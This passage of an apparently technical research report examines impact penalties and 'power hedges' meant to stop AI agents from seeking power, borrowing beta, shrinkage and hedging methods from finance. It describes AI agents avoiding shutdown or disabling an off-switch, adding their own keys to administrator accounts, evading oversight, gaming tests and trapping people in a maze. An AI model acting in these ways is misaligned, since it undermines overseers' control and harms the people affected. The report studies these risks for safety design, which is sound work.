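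The denominator can also shrink the penalty for large gains in power. A commenter on Turner's proposal pointed out that if the best available action is extremely good, actions that are merely very good incur only a small penalty. An agent might sacrifice its chance of colonising distant galaxies to gain control of the Milky Way.

Replacing the denominator with a constant doesn't solve the problem. Shah showed that if doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, and the agent never does worse than nothing, the penalty amounts to subtracting an amount proportional to V*(s) at every step. This is like the per-step penalty on POWER, except that it applies to the agent's prospects for its own goal. The better a state is for that goal, the more the penalty discourages the agent from reaching it.

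An original calculation for the factory manager supports parts of both sides' arguments. Suppose the factory earns 10 a day when it is running. At a discount rate of 0.9, a working factory is then worth 100. A repair or an expansion takes one day, during which the factory earns nothing.

| Day's work | Gain in total reward | Penalty | Worth doing if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a working factory | 10 | 0 | at any level |
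| Repairing a broken factory | 90 | 1.11λ | below 81 |
| Doubling capacity | 80 | 1.11λ | below 72 |
| Tripling capacity | 170 | 1.11λ | below 153 |

The manager can run the factory without penalty, as Turner intended. But a repair brings the same penalty as an expansion of any size, so a λ high enough to prevent the tripling also prevents repairs, and the first breakdown ends production.

Running the factory incurs no penalty only because the reward is for making paperclips. If the employer instead rewarded the manager each day for the number of paperclips in the warehouse, each day's production would improve the next state, and running the factory would also incur a penalty of 1.11λ a day.

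### Harm that brings no power

Krakovna objected that the penalty works directly against the task. She expected the agent either to do nothing or simply to maximise its reward, depending on λ. The factory and the office show that behaviour between these extremes is possible, but the range of useful λ values may be narrow, and designers would have to find it separately for each task.

She also objected that the agent's own goal is a poor guide to what people care about. If it were a good guide, they wouldn't need an impact penalty. Random goals at least have a decent chance of covering the outcomes that matter. Turner replied that the formula was for very capable systems, for which seizing power might be the main danger. Such a system would avoid breaking vases to stay out of trouble, as long as people still had power over it.

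Krakovna doubted that harm and power are so closely linked. She imagined an AI system that designs new viruses and accidentally lets one escape from the laboratory, causing a pandemic that kills most or all life on Earth. If the pandemic doesn't help the system design viruses, the penalty does nothing to prevent it. Yet the penalty does discourage the system from reading biology textbooks, because they would help it design viruses. Accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could also devastate the world without anyone taking it over.

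TurnTrout allows for exceptions, such as an AI that triggers a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. The conjecture is about what makes catastrophic plans optimal. It assumes that people still have good prospects if they keep control of the future, and that agents realistically have a reason to take that control away only if they want power for their own goals. But an agent could cause a pandemic simply because it has no reason to prevent one. If containing the virus takes any effort, the optimal plan for an agent that is indifferent to the consequences is not to contain it.

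In the comments on TurnTrout's post, Joe Collman pointed out that the conjecture's wording is also too weak for the argument. People teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but it doesn't follow that they would tend to live if they had oxygen. Collman suggested stating instead that if a goal isn't evil and its optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. The virus example is a problem for this stronger version.

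Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true. If it is true, he gave an 85% chance that an agent that truly didn't gain power would avoid catastrophe, so the chance that both hold is about 60%. He was much less confident about turning the idea into mathematics, and gave a 25% chance that any simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

### What is left after the hedge

In hedging terms, Turner's proposal uses the agent's own goal as the index. An investor who owns a share and sells the same share short has no exposure to the market or to the company. Likewise, a goal's exposure to itself is 1, so its residual is 0 in every state. A full hedge leaves only the immediate reward, such as the day's paperclips, which is why Shah expected a short-sighted agent.

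Shah described how an agent's prospects of achieving its own goal might serve as a proxy for its power. Power could be an underlying factor that, as long as it stays low, leaves people able to pursue their own goals almost as well as they could without the agent. A penalty that limits the agent's prospects of achieving its own goal might then also limit its power. Shah doubted that this would work unless the penalty was strong enough to stop the agent from doing anything.

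An agent's own goal is a good index of power only when little of the goal is left after the hedge. If POWER explains 95% of the variance in a goal's attainable utility, the goal is a good measure of power, but the standard deviation of its residual is only 22% of the original. If POWER explains 30%, the residual's standard deviation is 84% of the original, but the goal is a poor measure of power.

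Turner later concluded that penalising an agent for becoming better at its own goal works worse than penalising its average gain across many goals. That average is essentially POWER, so this is a return to the power hedge. The hedge still can't help much with a goal whose returns come mostly through power. Making as much money as possible is the goal most like an index fund, which has almost no return left once it is hedged against the market. An AI system that had to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would have the same problem because, as Turner accepts, it would need a great deal of power.

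The tasks that leave the largest residual are those an agent can do well with the resources it already has. Translating documents as they arrive, answering customers' questions and running a factory at its present capacity all bring a steady reward, and even the own-goal penalty hardly affects them until something breaks. Putting a strawberry on a plate should also leave a large residual, because more power barely improves the chance of success.

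For long projects, the choice of index matters more. Each chapter an AI system writes of a novel makes it more able to finish that novel, but hardly more able to do anything else. The own-goal penalty applies to every chapter, while a hedge against POWER would barely penalise them. For an agent trying to cure cancer, knowing which mutations drive a particular tumour is useful mainly for treating it, but laboratories, money and computing capacity help with almost any goal, so a power hedge would make the agent slower to acquire them.

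## Estimating power and a goal's exposure to it

A hedge against POWER requires three quantities: the POWER of each state, the attainable utility of the agent's own goal in that state, and the slope that relates the two. The toy buildings were small enough to calculate all three exactly. For a realistic agent, designers would have to estimate them, and an error in POWER affects the hedge differently from an error in attainable utility.

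### What each estimate costs

If designers can list every state, they can find a goal's attainable utilities by starting with rough values and repeatedly updating each state's value from those of the states that can follow it. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most the discount rate. At a rate of 0.99, removing 99% of the error takes up to about 460 passes. Estimating POWER requires repeating this process for every goal in the index, so an index of 100 goals takes about 100 times as much computation as one goal. Estimating the slope takes almost no extra computation, since it is a regression on numbers the designers already have.

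Designers could save work by sampling a few goals, but the result would then depend on which goals they drew. This report calculates that in the building with three wings, a sample of 20 random goals, as in the power penalty experiment, would give the two-room wing more POWER than the three-room wing about 11% of the time.

Larger environments have too many states to list, so the agent has to learn values from experience. In SafeLife, the AUP agent spent a million steps learning the values for a single auxiliary goal. At that rate, 100 goals would take 100 million steps, although a network that learned the values for many goals from the same experience might need far fewer.

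Learned values are least reliable in states the agent has never visited, where the network estimates value from states that look similar. If the agent visits a state it has overestimated, it gets lower rewards than predicted and training corrects the estimate, but nothing corrects the estimate for a state it never reaches. Q-learning can spread the error, because it updates each state using the highest estimate among the next actions, which is often too high.

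This is a particular problem for a power hedge because developers try to keep agents out of the most powerful states. An agent in training will rarely have administrator access to all of a company's computer systems. If that state has a POWER of 0.95 but the network assigns it 0.7, the highest value it has learned elsewhere, the penalty for reaching it is too low by 0.25 times the hedge ratio.

### How noise in POWER weakens the hedge

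Errors in POWER also affect the slope. Suppose measured POWER is the true value plus noise that is unrelated to either POWER or the goal's value. In the regression formula, the noise adds nothing to the covariance with the goal's value, but it does add to the variance of measured POWER:

estimated slope = Cov(V_R, POWER) / [Var(POWER) + Var(noise)]

= b × Var(POWER) / [Var(POWER) + Var(noise)]

Statisticians call this *attenuation*. If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of POWER, the estimated slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8 times the true exposure, so a fifth of the exposure stays unhedged. A goal with an exposure of 1.5 would get a hedge ratio of 1.2, leaving 0.3 unhedged, the same error that cost the investor $30,000. In the building with three wings, estimating POWER from about 15 random goals would produce roughly this much noise.

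In *Best Practice for Cost-of-Capital Estimates*, Levi and Welch (2017) simulated 5,000 companies whose true betas had a standard deviation of 0.5 and never changed, then added measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. Without the errors, a regression of one period's betas on the previous period's would have a slope of 1. With them, the slope was 0.74, which matches the formula's 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09).

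Noise in the goal's own value does less damage. It makes the estimated slope less certain but doesn't bias it unless it is correlated with the noise in POWER. If both estimates come from the same flawed model of the world, their errors may be positively correlated, which could make the estimated exposure too high.

Designers can't find the missing fifth by testing the hedged objective against the same measure of POWER, because the regression guarantees that its exposure to that measure is zero.

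The designers could estimate how much noise in measured POWER shrinks the slopes by splitting their data. In this check, which is original to this report, they would measure POWER with one half of the data and each goal's value with the other. True exposures average 1 over the goals in the index, but if the noise in the two halves is independent, the measured slopes average Var(POWER)/[Var(POWER) + Var(noise)]. If that average were 0.8, the designers would divide every slope by 0.8. If they used the same data for both, noise that raised measured POWER would also raise the goals' measured values, and the slopes would average 1 however noisy the data were. The check can't reveal errors common to both halves, such as a network's wrong guess about a state it has never seen.

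### Shrinking an exposure towards the average

A slope can be wrong even if POWER is known exactly, because the slope is estimated from a limited number of observations of one goal. Investors have the same problem with betas and reduce it by using what they know about other shares. In 1971 Marshall Blume showed that extreme betas tend to be followed by less extreme ones and suggested moving every estimate part of the way towards the average.

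Oldrich Vasicek's *A Note on Using Cross-sectional Information in Bayesian Estimation of Security Betas* (1973) makes the size of the move depend on how noisy each estimate is:

adjusted beta = w × estimated beta + (1 − w) × average beta, where w = S²/(S² + SE²)

S is the standard deviation of true betas across shares, and SE is the standard error of this share's estimate. Vasicek and Merton (2015), in *Finance, Economics, and Mathematics*, explain the reasoning with a share whose estimated beta is 0.2. Most betas lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so an estimate of 0.2 is more likely to be too low than too high.

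Levi and Welch tested this on 4,750 shares, using betas from 2012 to predict those for 2013. The unadjusted betas explained about 50% of the variation and Vasicek's explained 57%. Shrinking Vasicek's betas again, by a quarter, raised the figure to 64%. They recommend the second adjustment because true betas also change over time, which Vasicek's formula ignores.

Lally (1998), in *An Examination of Blume and Vasicek Betas*, points out that users of the formula tend to mistakenly set S to the spread of the estimated betas, which is wider than the spread of the true ones because it includes the noise. With the numbers from the simulation, this mistake raises the weight on a share's own estimate from the correct 0.74 to 0.79, so the adjustment is too small.

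The average exposure of goals in the index is 1, so 1 is the natural starting estimate when designers know nothing else about a goal. Suppose they then estimate a new goal's exposure at 0.4 with a standard error of 0.5, and true exposures have a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the two spreads are equal, the estimate and the average get equal weight, and the adjusted exposure is 0.7.

However, exposures to power may vary far more than betas do. In the building with three wings, their standard deviation is about 1.4. With that much variation, the adjusted exposure would be only about 0.47, and knowing that the average is 1 would help very little. The average is also the wrong starting point if the new goal differs systematically from the goals in the index. For example, an index of ambitious business projects would give a poor prior for a translation task.

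Designers could instead start from the average exposure of similar goals, but they would need to decide which similarities matter. For a company with no price history, Levi and Welch recommend using the betas of companies of similar size, which explain up to about 35% of the variation. Industry averages, which textbooks recommend as a remedy for noisy betas, explain only 4%. Translating medical documents and curing cancer are both medical goals, but their exposures to power are probably very different. It may be better to group goals by how much they could gain from additional resources, or by how open-ended they are.

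A designer may also want to set the hedge ratio above the adjusted exposure. An investor loses about as much from hedging too much as from hedging too little, so the best estimate of exposure is also the best ratio. A designer may worry more about hedging too little, because that leaves the agent with an incentive to gain power. In the example above, the adjusted exposure is 0.7, with a remaining standard deviation of about 0.35. Adding one standard deviation would give a ratio of 1.05, but the agent would perform somewhat worse.

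### Gains that appear late

Shrinkage assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but stale prices make estimates of beta too low. Many hedge funds own securities that rarely trade, so their month-end reports may use old prices. If the market falls in March, part of a fund's loss may not appear until April or May. A regression that compares the fund's March return with the market's March return misses the delayed part.

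Asness, Krail and Liew's *Do Hedge Funds Hedge?* (2001) found that simple monthly betas greatly understated hedge funds' exposure to the stock market. It added the market's returns from earlier months to the regression and summed the slopes, a method Elroy Dimson had developed for rarely traded shares. Cochrane's *Problem Set 8 answers* did the same for a hedge fund index from 1994 to 2000. The index had a beta of 0.40 when the regression included only the market's return in the same month. Adding three earlier months gave slopes of 0.43, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.05, which sum to 0.80. An investor who hedged with the simple beta would have removed only half the exposure.

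The gap has been smaller since then. For 2000 to 2013, Cochrane finds a beta of 0.23 without the earlier months and 0.32 with them. *Hedge fund alpha and beta corrected for stale pricing* (Godwin, 2022) uses a different correction and index, and finds a beta of 0.39 uncorrected and 0.46 corrected for 2010 to 2020.

Godwin also explains how large the error should be. If a reported return is a weighted average of the true returns for this month and earlier months, the simple beta equals the true beta times this month's weight. If that weight is 60%, a fund with a true beta of 1 appears to have a beta of 0.6.

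An agent's gains from power can also take time to appear. Suppose a developer gives an agent a larger computing budget, which immediately raises the power index by 0.1. The agent's success rate at its task rises by 4 percentage points that week, another 3 the next week and another 2 the week after, as it finds ways to use the budget. The same-week slope is 0.4, but the slopes for the three weeks sum to 0.9. A hedge ratio of 0.4 would leave more than half of the exposure unhedged.

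The index may instead lag behind the goal's value. For example, obtaining a password might improve an agent's prospects at once, but the index would change only when the agent logs in. The designer would then have to compare the goal's value with later changes in the index. AUP's one-step comparison had a related weakness, since it missed most of what the agent gained by disabling its off-switch.

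Longer intervals help with both kinds of delay. Cochrane gets a beta of 0.61 without any lags by using annual returns for 1994 to 2000. A designer could similarly compare situations several weeks apart. That would leave fewer comparisons and a noisier estimate of the slope, and any fixed interval would still miss gains that arrive after it ends.

Some exposures appear only in rare conditions. Cochrane finds that funds described as "equity market neutral" had a beta of 0.07 when the market rose but 0.54 when it fell. This difference did not show up in the data until 2008, fourteen years after the series began. Similarly, the amounts of power available in ordinary tests could do little to help an AI achieve its goal, while control of its own servers could help a great deal. More observations of ordinary situations would not reveal this exposure.

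### Power in the preferences of language models

The estimates so far assume that the designer has a reward function to evaluate. Developers train language models in stages on text, human ratings and task rewards, which doesn't give them a table of how much the resulting model values each state. Researchers have tried to infer these values from the model's choices.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs from a set of 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and asked repeatedly. They then fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

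Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If μ(x) is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. This fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

To look for power-seeking, Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. They scored coercive power, which relies on physical force, separately from non-coercive power. A model's "power alignment" is the correlation between these scores and its fitted utilities. For non-coercive power, the correlation was moderately high in most models. For coercive power, it fell as models became more capable and tended to be strongly negative in larger models, although it was still high in some capable models.

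The trend for non-coercive power is less certain. In the first version of *Utility Engineering*, power alignment rose slightly with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.33), but the revised version reports no increase or decrease with scale. For coercive power, the first version gives a correlation of −0.52 with MMLU, and the revision still reports a decline. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are much less capable than current ones, so the trend may not have continued.

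A preference for power could mean that a model values power for its own sake or that it expects power to lead to other things it values. *Utility Engineering* tests whether models value situations for what they lead to, using 20 simple processes in which each of two starting situations leads to a good or bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models' ratings of the starting situations more closely matched the value of the likely endings. The pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. If this holds for outcomes that involve power, a fitted utility is closer to attainable utility, which a hedge needs, than to an immediate reward.

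### Why a correlation can't serve as a hedge ratio

Even then, power alignment would not provide a hedge ratio. It is a correlation, which measures how closely two things move together, while a hedge ratio requires a beta, which measures how far one moves when the other does. *Hedging on Hedge Funds* (2016), a note from the investment firm AQR, gives the example of a fund with 10% in stocks and 90% in cash. Its correlation with the stock market is 1, because stocks cause all its ups and downs, but its beta is only 0.1. A fund with 40% in stocks and 60% in cash also has a correlation of 1, but needs four times the hedge.

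The two measures are related by

beta = correlation × (standard deviation of the share ÷ standard deviation of the market)

In *Shrinking beta*, Blitz, Swinkels and colleagues found that investors can predict betas better by shrinking the correlation and the relative volatility separately. Power alignment measures only the correlation, so two language models could both have a power alignment of 0.5 even if a given gain in power counted ten times as much in one model's objective as in the other's.

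The missing part is hard to recover from choices between outcomes. Multiplying every μ and σ in the fitted model by ten doesn't change its predicted choices, so the scale of the utilities is arbitrary. A designer would have to include outcomes from the task itself, such as finishing a report correctly, and measure how much task success the model would give up for a given gain in power. The power scores also need a fixed scale, since they are ratings of written descriptions and not estimates of POWER.

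### Whether stated preferences guide behaviour

A more basic objection is that a model's choices in a questionnaire may predict little of what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated the questionnaire method and found coherent preferences, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model ranked either highly or near the bottom.

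The prize made no clear difference to the quality of the work. Judges who didn't know which prize was on offer preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. The models could do better, since work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They did worse when success would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no named cause. The preferred outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether a preference for power affects behaviour, but it undermines the assumption that a high fitted utility works as an incentive.

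There is some evidence on the other side. *Utility Engineering* reports that, in open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences. For example, they preferred short versions of tedious tasks and avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. These choices affected what the models did next, but the tasks didn't offer power.

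A model's preferences may also depend on the character it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trains a linear model to predict fitted utilities from a language model's internal activity, and finds that an "evil" persona reverses the sign of the signal. If exposure to power changes in the same way, a hedge ratio estimated from a model's usual persona could have the wrong sign for another persona.

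### Measuring behaviour

Other researchers look for power-seeking in what models write or do. In *Cortex* (2026), a judge model rates answers from 1 to 4 according to whether they express a desire for power or acknowledge its value. Such a score has the same weakness as the questionnaires, because it depends on what a model writes about power rather than how it uses any power it has.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer. It defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting shutdown beyond what a task required. For example, a model asked to configure remote logins might also add its own key to the main administrator account. Five specialised judge models looked for such actions, and the researchers used human ratings to correct for the judges' overreporting.

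Across 2,800 tasks, the corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. Some versions of the test threatened to terminate models that passed fewer than 70% of their tasks. When the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so the low rates probably aren't due to the judges missing obvious cases. Gaming the tests and resisting changes to goals were more common than power-seeking.

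The baseline in *SysAdmin* is useful for a hedge because it separates the power a task needs from any extra power the agent takes. But the result is how often an agent seeks power, while a hedge ratio depends on how much the agent would gain from it. An agent could have a high exposure and still never seek power in these tests, because its training discouraged doing so or it saw no good opportunity. Rare power-seeking is also hard to rule out. If a model never sought power in its 400 tasks, the usual 95% upper bound on its rate in similar tasks would still be about 0.75%.

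### Varying an agent's power on purpose

Developers could estimate exposure more directly by changing an agent's budget, tools or permissions and measuring how well it does. The following procedure is original to this report, and nobody appears to have tried using it to set a hedge ratio.

Suppose web access and a larger computing budget raise an agent's average success rate over 50 varied tasks from 40% to 60%. Its success rate rises from 90% to 92% at translation and from 30% to 70% at market research. With the average as the power index, translation has an exposure of 0.1 and market research an exposure of 2. The developer doesn't need to know the agent's own goals to make this comparison, because it measures how well the agent can do at goals the developer supplies.

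Estimating the index would require fairly few runs, because chance errors on different tasks tend to cancel. Testing 20 combinations of resources, with four attempts at each of the 50 tasks per combination, would take 4,000 runs. If the agent succeeds about half the time, the average success rate for each combination has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points across the combinations, the noise variance is an eighth of the signal variance, and attenuation lowers each slope by about 11%.

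Estimating the exposure of an individual task takes more data. With four attempts per combination, the estimated exposure of one task has a standard error of at least 0.56, which is too large to distinguish a typical goal from one with no exposure. Making 100 attempts per combination for the task the agent will do would reduce the standard error to about 0.11 and take another 1,920 runs. For the other tasks, shrinkage would take fewer runs.

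These runs measure what an agent does, whereas attainable utility depends on the best it could do. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested produced worse work for harmful causes, and an agent might hold back when it has unusual permissions, which would make its exposure look too low. Developers would need to train or prompt the agent to do its best under every combination, including those it would normally refuse to use.

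The safest combinations to test are also the least informative about extreme power. A developer can double an agent's budget and measure how much its market research improves, but can't give it control of a bank or a national power grid for the same test. To estimate those effects, the developer has to extrapolate the slope beyond the tested range or build a simulation, whose accuracy is limited by its designers' guesses about what the agent could do with that much power.

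## How the factor and the exposures change

More data would reduce most of the errors described so far, because they come from measuring a fixed exposure badly. But the true exposure can also change. Suppose a designer estimates a goal's exposure at 0.6 in January and 1.2 in June, each with a standard error of 0.2. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Pooling the two periods would give an estimate of 0.9 with a smaller standard error, but it would be wrong for both periods.

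### An off-switch for the three wings

In the building with three wings, an exposure can double without any change in the goal. The following extension of that example is an original calculation. Suppose the developer installs an off-switch, which adds a fourth state, shutdown. Shutdown gives no reward under any goal, so its POWER and its value under every goal are 0.

When all four states have equal weight, goal B's exposure rises from about 0.46 to 0.99. Goal B gains little value from the extra POWER of the larger wings, but like every other goal it loses all its value at shutdown. Between shutdown and the average wing, its value rises by 1.05 per unit of POWER. The regression combines this steep slope with the shallow slope among the wings.

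| Hedge ratio for goal B | Best choice | Reward per step | Hedged advantage over shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three-room wing | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.46 | Two-room wing | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | One-room wing | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | Shutdown | 0 | none |

With the new exposure, the hedged robot chooses the one-room wing instead of the two-room wing. Goal A's exposure rises only slightly, from 1.11 to 1.14, and the hedged robot with that goal still chooses the three-room wing. Across random goals, the common part of the variance rises from about 22% to 72%, because shutdown is equally bad for all of them.

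Even a small weight on shutdown has this effect. With a weight of 1%, goal B's exposure is already 0.62, and the robot goes to the one-room wing at any ratio above 0.6. Whether 0.46 or 0.99 is the better ratio depends on which decision the designer cares about. A ratio of 0.46 suits the choice among wings but leaves the robot with a strong reason to avoid shutdown. Raising it to 0.99 removes most of that reason but reduces the robot's reward by a seventh.

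### New tools, longer plans and different goals

A new tool can move an exposure in either direction. Suppose the original building, without the off-switch, gains a fourth room in its largest wing, which raises that wing's POWER from 0.75 to 0.8. If the new room is useless for goal B, the goal's exposure falls from 0.46 to 0.38. If the room gives a reward of 0.95 per step under goal B, the exposure rises to 1.14. So a designer who knows only that the agent has become more powerful can't tell which way to adjust the hedge.

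Exposure may also rise as an agent runs out of other ways to improve. A translation system might at first gain most from learning a client's vocabulary, and later only from more computing capacity. Fung and Hsieh (2011), in *The Risk in Hedge Fund Strategies*, find a loosely similar pattern among funds that buy some shares and short others. Funds that earn returns beyond what their market exposures explain tend to lose that advantage over time and become "beta-only". The causes are probably different, since translation has no obvious counterpart to competition for the same trades.

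The planning horizon changes which states are powerful. In the robot's first building, with the four single-room goals as the index, the landing has more POWER than the hall at a discount rate of 0.1 (0.75 against 0.325). At 0.9, the hall has more (0.925 against 0.75). Across the hall, the landing and the cupboard, the library goal's exposure falls from 2.04 to 1.48 as the discount rate rises, and the cupboard goal's rises from −2.12 to −0.44. A developer who retrains an agent for week-long projects instead of hour-long ones would need to re-estimate both POWER and the exposures.

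Changing the distribution of goals in the index also changes the exposures, as it changed the ranking of states earlier, even if the agent and its surroundings stay the same. Designers can at least see this change, because they make it themselves.

### Other agents

An agent's power also depends on what others around it can do. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, calculate POWER for two agents in a maze of 31 cells, one representing a person and the other a powerful AI system. The person first learns the best policy for each of many random goals while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the person's policies and train the AI against them, to represent an AI that learns so fast that people barely adapt in the meantime. Each agent's POWER at a given pair of positions is its average future reward from there over many pairs of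 goals.

The two agents' goals were statistically independent, but their POWERs were negatively correlated across positions, so what was good for one tended to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo varied the discount rate and whether the agents could occupy the same cell:

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

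Blocking made the short-sighted agents compete less, because both lost options when they stood side by side, but it made the far-sighted agents compete more. The AI had its highest POWER where it could trap the person in a dead-end corridor, and the person had little POWER there. The trap became valuable fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose above 0.9, so a designer who had measured POWER at 0.8 would have had no warning of it.

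In an earlier experiment on a grid of nine cells, Harris and Suo also varied how similar the agents' goals were. The correlation between the agents' POWERs stayed below zero until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

Some of this competition comes from how the experiments define goals. Each reward depends on the positions of both the AI and the person, so the person's prospects depend on where the AI goes even if neither can block the other. If each agent's goal concerned only its own position, the correlation would be zero when neither could block the other. Harris and Suo describe their results as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study, and report that the AI's behaviour during the person's training affected the results fairly strongly.

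Even so, the maze shows that a POWER index estimated for an agent working alone can miss the most powerful states it will reach alongside other agents. Teams of AI agents raise the same problem. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) argues that alignment among several agents depends on how they interact and must be treated as a changing process. Anthropic warned in 2026 that a group of agents can behave in misaligned ways even if its developers trained each one to be aligned. Neither source measures exposure to power, but an agent that can ask another agent to use an administrator account has more power than a test of the first agent alone would show.

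### Changing betas in hedge funds

Finance has better data on exposures that move. Patton and Ramadorai (2011), in *On the High-Frequency Dynamics of Hedge Fund Risk Exposures*, studied 14,194 funds from 1994 to 2009. In a simplified form with one market factor, their basic model is

return = alpha + (b + c × Z) × market return + residual

Z is something investors can observe beforehand, measured relative to its average, such as recent volatility or the cost of borrowing. The fund's usual beta is b, and c measures how much beta changes with Z. For an AI system, Z might be the agent's level of access or the length of its projects.

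Using monthly values of Z, Patton and Ramadorai could reject a constant exposure for 12% of funds. Adding daily values raised this to 22%. If every fund's exposure were constant, the test would still reject about 5% by chance. The test misses many funds with short or noisy records, and they estimate that exposures actually change in about half of all funds. Daily values added much less for mutual funds, which have less freedom to change their positions quickly.

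Lewellen and Nagel (2003), in *The Conditional CAPM does not Explain Asset-Pricing Anomalies*, test whether changing betas could explain why some groups of shares earn more than a standard theory predicts from their betas. They estimate betas separately in many short windows, so they don't have to choose Z. They conclude that betas and expected market returns would have to vary implausibly much to explain the extra returns.

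A changing beta affects a share's average return only to the extent that beta and the expected market return rise and fall together. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for beta and 0.5 percentage points for the expected monthly market return, the effect is at most 0.15 percentage points a month. A hedge could still be badly wrong in a particular month, but the errors would largely cancel over many months.

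### When exposures rise together

Errors don't cancel across a portfolio if all its exposures rise at once. Page and Panariello (2018), in *When Diversification Fails*, cite a portfolio of American and foreign shares, bonds and property whose beta rose from 0.65 to 0.95 in the 2008 crisis. An investor with $1,000,000 in it, hedged at the old beta, would have been short $650,000 of the index. That hedge would have worked well in the calm years. But if the market then fell 40% with the beta at 0.95, the portfolio would lose $380,000 and the short position would gain $260,000, leaving a loss of $120,000.

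The same applies to a developer with many AI agents. If the errors in 100 hedge ratios are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average error is typically only about 0.03. But if a new tool raises all 100 exposures by 0.3, the average error is 0.3. The exposures of goals in the index can't all rise together, because they always average 1 once the designer has updated the index. The exposures of goals outside the index can, like those of bonds in a portfolio hedged with a stock index.

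Page and Panariello find similar behaviour across many kinds of investment. The correlation between American and foreign shares was −17% in the best 1% of months for American shares and 87% in the worst 1%. All seven hedge fund styles they examined, including market-neutral funds, were more correlated with shares in sell-offs than in rallies. One explanation is that many funds in effect sell insurance against a crash, collecting small, steady gains until they have to pay out.

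Beta is a more reliable guide to losses for individual shares. Levi and Welch (2018), in *Market-Beta and Downside Risk*, sorted shares by the previous year's beta and looked at days when the market fell by about 0.9% or more. Low-beta shares lost 0.55% on average, which was more than the 0.3% their betas predicted but much less than the 2.3% that high-beta shares lost. Low-beta shares also lost less than high-beta shares in the four most famous crashes.

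Estimating a separate beta from falling markets did not help. A share's betas in rising and falling markets typically differed by about 0.5 in a given year, but a gap of that size predicted a gap of only 0.05 the next year. The ordinary beta predicted how a share would behave in later falling markets better than the falling-market beta did, because it used about twice as much data.

Other studies find lasting asymmetries among groups of shares. Ang and Chen, in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, report that among companies of a given size, the asymmetries are larger for low-beta shares, much as shutdown affected goal B's exposure far more than goal A's. Hong, Tu and Zhou, in *Asymmetries in Stock Returns*, find them in portfolios sorted by company size or recent performance, but not in those sorted by book value relative to price.

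A designer should therefore be wary of using a separate exposure for every condition in which a few test results look different. The case for a separate exposure is stronger when the difference has a known cause. For example, we know without thousands of observations that an agent can't do its task after shutdown.

Goal B depends heavily on having some power but barely benefits from more. The reverse pattern is more dangerous because a hedge fitted to ordinary increases in power is weakest where the agent could gain the most. The AI that gains little from power until it controls its own servers is an example.

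### Three ways to adjust the hedge

The simplest remedy is to keep re-estimating the exposure. This requires choosing how much old data to use, since a short window is noisy and a long one is out of date. Suppose each week's estimate has a standard error of 0.5, and the true exposure moves at random by about 0.1 a week. If the designer averages the last n weekly estimates, the variance of the error is

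0.25/n + 0.01 × (n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n)

The first term is noise and the second is staleness. The typical error is smallest, at 0.23, with a window of about nine weeks. It is 0.5 with a one-week window and about 0.42 with a full year. Based on the earlier figures for testing an agent with different resources, each weekly estimate would take about 100 runs for one task, plus the runs needed to update the power index.

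Re-estimation works for slow drift but not for sudden jumps. If goal B's exposure rose overnight from 0.46 to 0.99, a nine-week average would reflect only a ninth of the change after one week. The agent could gain a lot of power in the meantime.

A designer could instead set the hedge for the worst plausible exposure. The hedge then needs no updating as long as the estimate of that exposure is high enough, but it always reduces the agent's reward. Under goal B, using 0.99 instead of 0.46 lowers the reward from 0.70 to 0.60 even on days when nobody would have used the off-switch.

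The worst case is also easy to overestimate. Suppose a goal's true exposure is 1 in each of ten conditions, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5. The largest of the ten estimates will average about 1.77. In the building with the off-switch, any ratio above 1.2 makes shutdown the robot's best choice under goal A or goal B, so a designer who used the highest estimate as the ratio without shrinking it first could end up with a robot that switches itself off.

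The remaining option is to limit the agent to situations like those in which the designer tested the hedge. If the agent gets a new tool, a longer project or new colleagues, it has to stop until someone has estimated its exposure again. This protects against sudden changes whose size nobody can guess, provided someone notices them. It restricts the agent mainly on new and ambitious tasks, where a capable agent might be most useful. People may also be tempted to approve each extension without testing it properly.

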